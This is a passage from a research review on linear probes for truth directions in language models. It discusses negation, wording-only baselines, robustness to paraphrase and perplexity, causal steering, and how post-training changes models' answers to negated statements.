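| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

They set a low standard by counting any AUC above 0.5 as success. They also used only one layer for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, so a later layer might have worked better.

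The middle layers also stand out in *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026), which compared truth directions with and without a supporting or conflicting passage in the prompt. In four models, the two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and most alike in the middle ones.

These findings concern facts a model can look up in memory. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". For these and for arithmetic, true and false statements separated only in later layers, and probes generalised less well as the number of steps grew. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the direction. So a direction that handles "not" in one kind of sentence is not a general detector of truth.

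### How much the wording gives away

A probe could score well because the wording of a statement predicts its label. The obvious check resembles the hypothesis-only baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short sequences of characters and words from the statements used by Marks and Tegmark, with no access to a language model. Their score is a floor, and the probe gets credit for the share of the remaining distance it covers:

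$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

For most of the datasets the floor was close to chance. On the number comparisons it reached 97% to 99%, so a high probe score within those datasets is almost worthless as evidence. Transfer between datasets held up much better:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Truth probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish translations | 49% | up to 97% |
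| Plain and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% to 99% |

In the first row, U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94.

This floor covers only spelling and word choice. A probe could also respond to how probable a sentence is as text, which short sequences of letters don't reveal. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B gives to a plain Spanish translation correlates with its truth at 0.95. For negated translations, the correlation is −0.89, because "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean" is an unlikely start for a sentence that ends in "giraffe". A probe that treats probable text as true would therefore fail in the second row. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate probable from improbable text, and these did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. The 96% to 99% in that row is the best evidence here that a model represents truth and not just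 a feature of the wording.

### Unfamiliar wording

Negation changes a sentence's meaning, so for paraphrase data it is more relevant to ask whether the separation between true and false statements survives changes that preserve meaning. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using ten models and four datasets. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. For each version, they trained a new probe on altered statements and tested it on others altered in the same way, so a low score can't be the result of training the probe only on ordinary sentences.

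They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\ldots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

where u₁ to u_N are the pieces of text in order. It is high when the model gives low probability to the text that actually comes next.

On a set of simple true and false statements, Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUC of at least 0.96 for separating true from false. The AUC fell as the statements' perplexity rose, both for linear probes and for small neural networks. It also fell when the model was asked directly whether each statement was true. The same decline appeared on MMLU exam questions that the model normally answers correctly, so getting a question right in its usual form didn't make the separation more robust. Translation lowered the AUC more than the translated text's perplexity would suggest.

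If that is right, paraphrase training can't rely entirely on an existing distinction between true and false that holds across wordings, and may have to build part of it. But the alterations are a harsh test, because a typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the statement, and a machine translation can contain mistakes. Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases, which they consider hard to generate reliably. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because they report slopes of −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, probe and dataset.

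Negation was the exception, as the AUC hardly fell when neural-network probes were trained on negated statements. Haller and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes and not from the models, but this is too strong because every statement in their negated set has its truth value reversed. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting whether the two things mentioned belong together and swapping the labels, even if the model did not take "not" into account.

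Another problem is that people supply the labels. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out that a model may have no information about whether Bissau is in Congo, even though people can check this on a map. They tested 16 open models with statements that included invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Common probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false, and in some settings the probes were less accurate than asking the model.

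### A readable distinction may go unused

To find out whether a model uses a direction in its activations, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change. Shapira and colleagues did this and traced deference to users and deference to better sources partly to the same weights. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the model's activations for false statements, then checked whether the model called those statements true. They scored the result from 0, meaning no effect, to 1, meaning the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as it did true ones.

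In LLaMA-2-13B, two directions learned from city statements had different effects on the model's answers about Spanish translations. The direction found by logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear classifier, scored 0.13, while the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.77. The two probes classified the translations about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model's answers depend on its direction.

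Adding examples doesn't always change a probe's accuracy and its effect on the model's answers in the same way. Adding negated statements about cities raised the averaged direction's score for its effect on answers from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements lowered the number direction's score from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made that probe more accurate. A direction based on probable and improbable text scored 0.70, so a large effect on answers doesn't prove that a direction represents truth either.

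### Negated statements before and after post-training

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares what probes can read from a model with what the model answers, using six base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China".

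Laubrock measures both probes and answers with d′, a score from research on human perception:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

For answers, AUC is the chance that the model leans more towards "True" for a random true statement than for a random false one. The function z converts this chance into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero is no better than guessing, 0.80 corresponds to an AUC of 71%, and 3.10 to nearly 99%. A negative d′ means that the model tends to rank false statements above true ones. With 748 pairs of statements, the highest possible d′ is 4.54. An overall bias towards "False" doesn't lower d′, which matters because two of the base models answered "False" almost every time.

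| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The two Gemma base models seldom gave either "True" or "False" much probability, so their scores are less reliable. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. On plain statements about varied facts, post-training barely changed the score for OLMo 2's answers (1.79 before, 1.84 after), which was already close to the probe's score (2.15). Post-training helped where the answers fell short of the information in the activations, which favours the missed connection account.

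However, the perfect probe scores are weaker support than they look. Laubrock trained these probes only on negated statements, so they could succeed by detecting mismatched cities and countries, like the probes of Haller and colleagues. In the base models, probes trained on plain statements ranked the negated ones backwards, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After fine-tuning, these values rose to 0.69 and 3.05. The base models clearly represented which city belongs to which country, but may not have combined that with "not" until fine-tuning. Poulis and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, so the recovery they saw in the middle layers might also be partly due to post-training. Training one probe on both plain and negated statements would be a better test of the base models.

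Laubrock also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models while they processed the same prompt. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the words of the statement, at layer 12, produced 82% of the improvement. The base model's later layers could already use the new activations, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement. In Apertus, the same copying produced at most 23% of the improvement, while copying activations at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, produced 96% by layer 10. A missing connection therefore describes Apertus fairly well, but OLMo 2 only partly.

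These results don't isolate the effect of counterexample data. A text search of OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, and a sample suggests that Apertus's data contains about 2,300. Laubrock didn't retrain the models without these requests, so the improvement could have come from mathematics and reasoning exercises, which also reward careful reading.

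### Connecting answers to the wrong feature

Laubrock did test the effect of labelled examples directly on another task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Each training run gave the OLMo 2 base model the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs added about 2,000 judgments of news articles with correct labels, some added the same judgments with random labels, and some added an unrelated question about each article's topic. These are the d′ scores of the answers:

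| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training articles | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Articles from a local newspaper | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels taught the model something that carried over to textbook summaries and to articles from a different AI writer, but it made the model do worse than chance on chat messages.

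Probes on the texts gave nearly the same results before and after training, so the examples had mainly changed which information the answers used. To identify that information, Laubrock trained a probe on news articles in the original base model and applied it to the chats. It ranked them backwards, with a d′ of −0.44. Across chats, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained with correct labels, compared with 0.04 for random labels. Classifiers using only word or character sequences from the same news articles predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43.

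About 2,000 correct examples had connected the answers to a feature the model already represented. That feature marks AI writing in news but human writing in chats. The experiment covers one model and a task in which word frequencies separate the classes about as well as probes do, so the danger may be smaller for judgments of truth. But it shows how counterexamples could connect a model's answers to its existing representations and still leave it relying on a surface cue.
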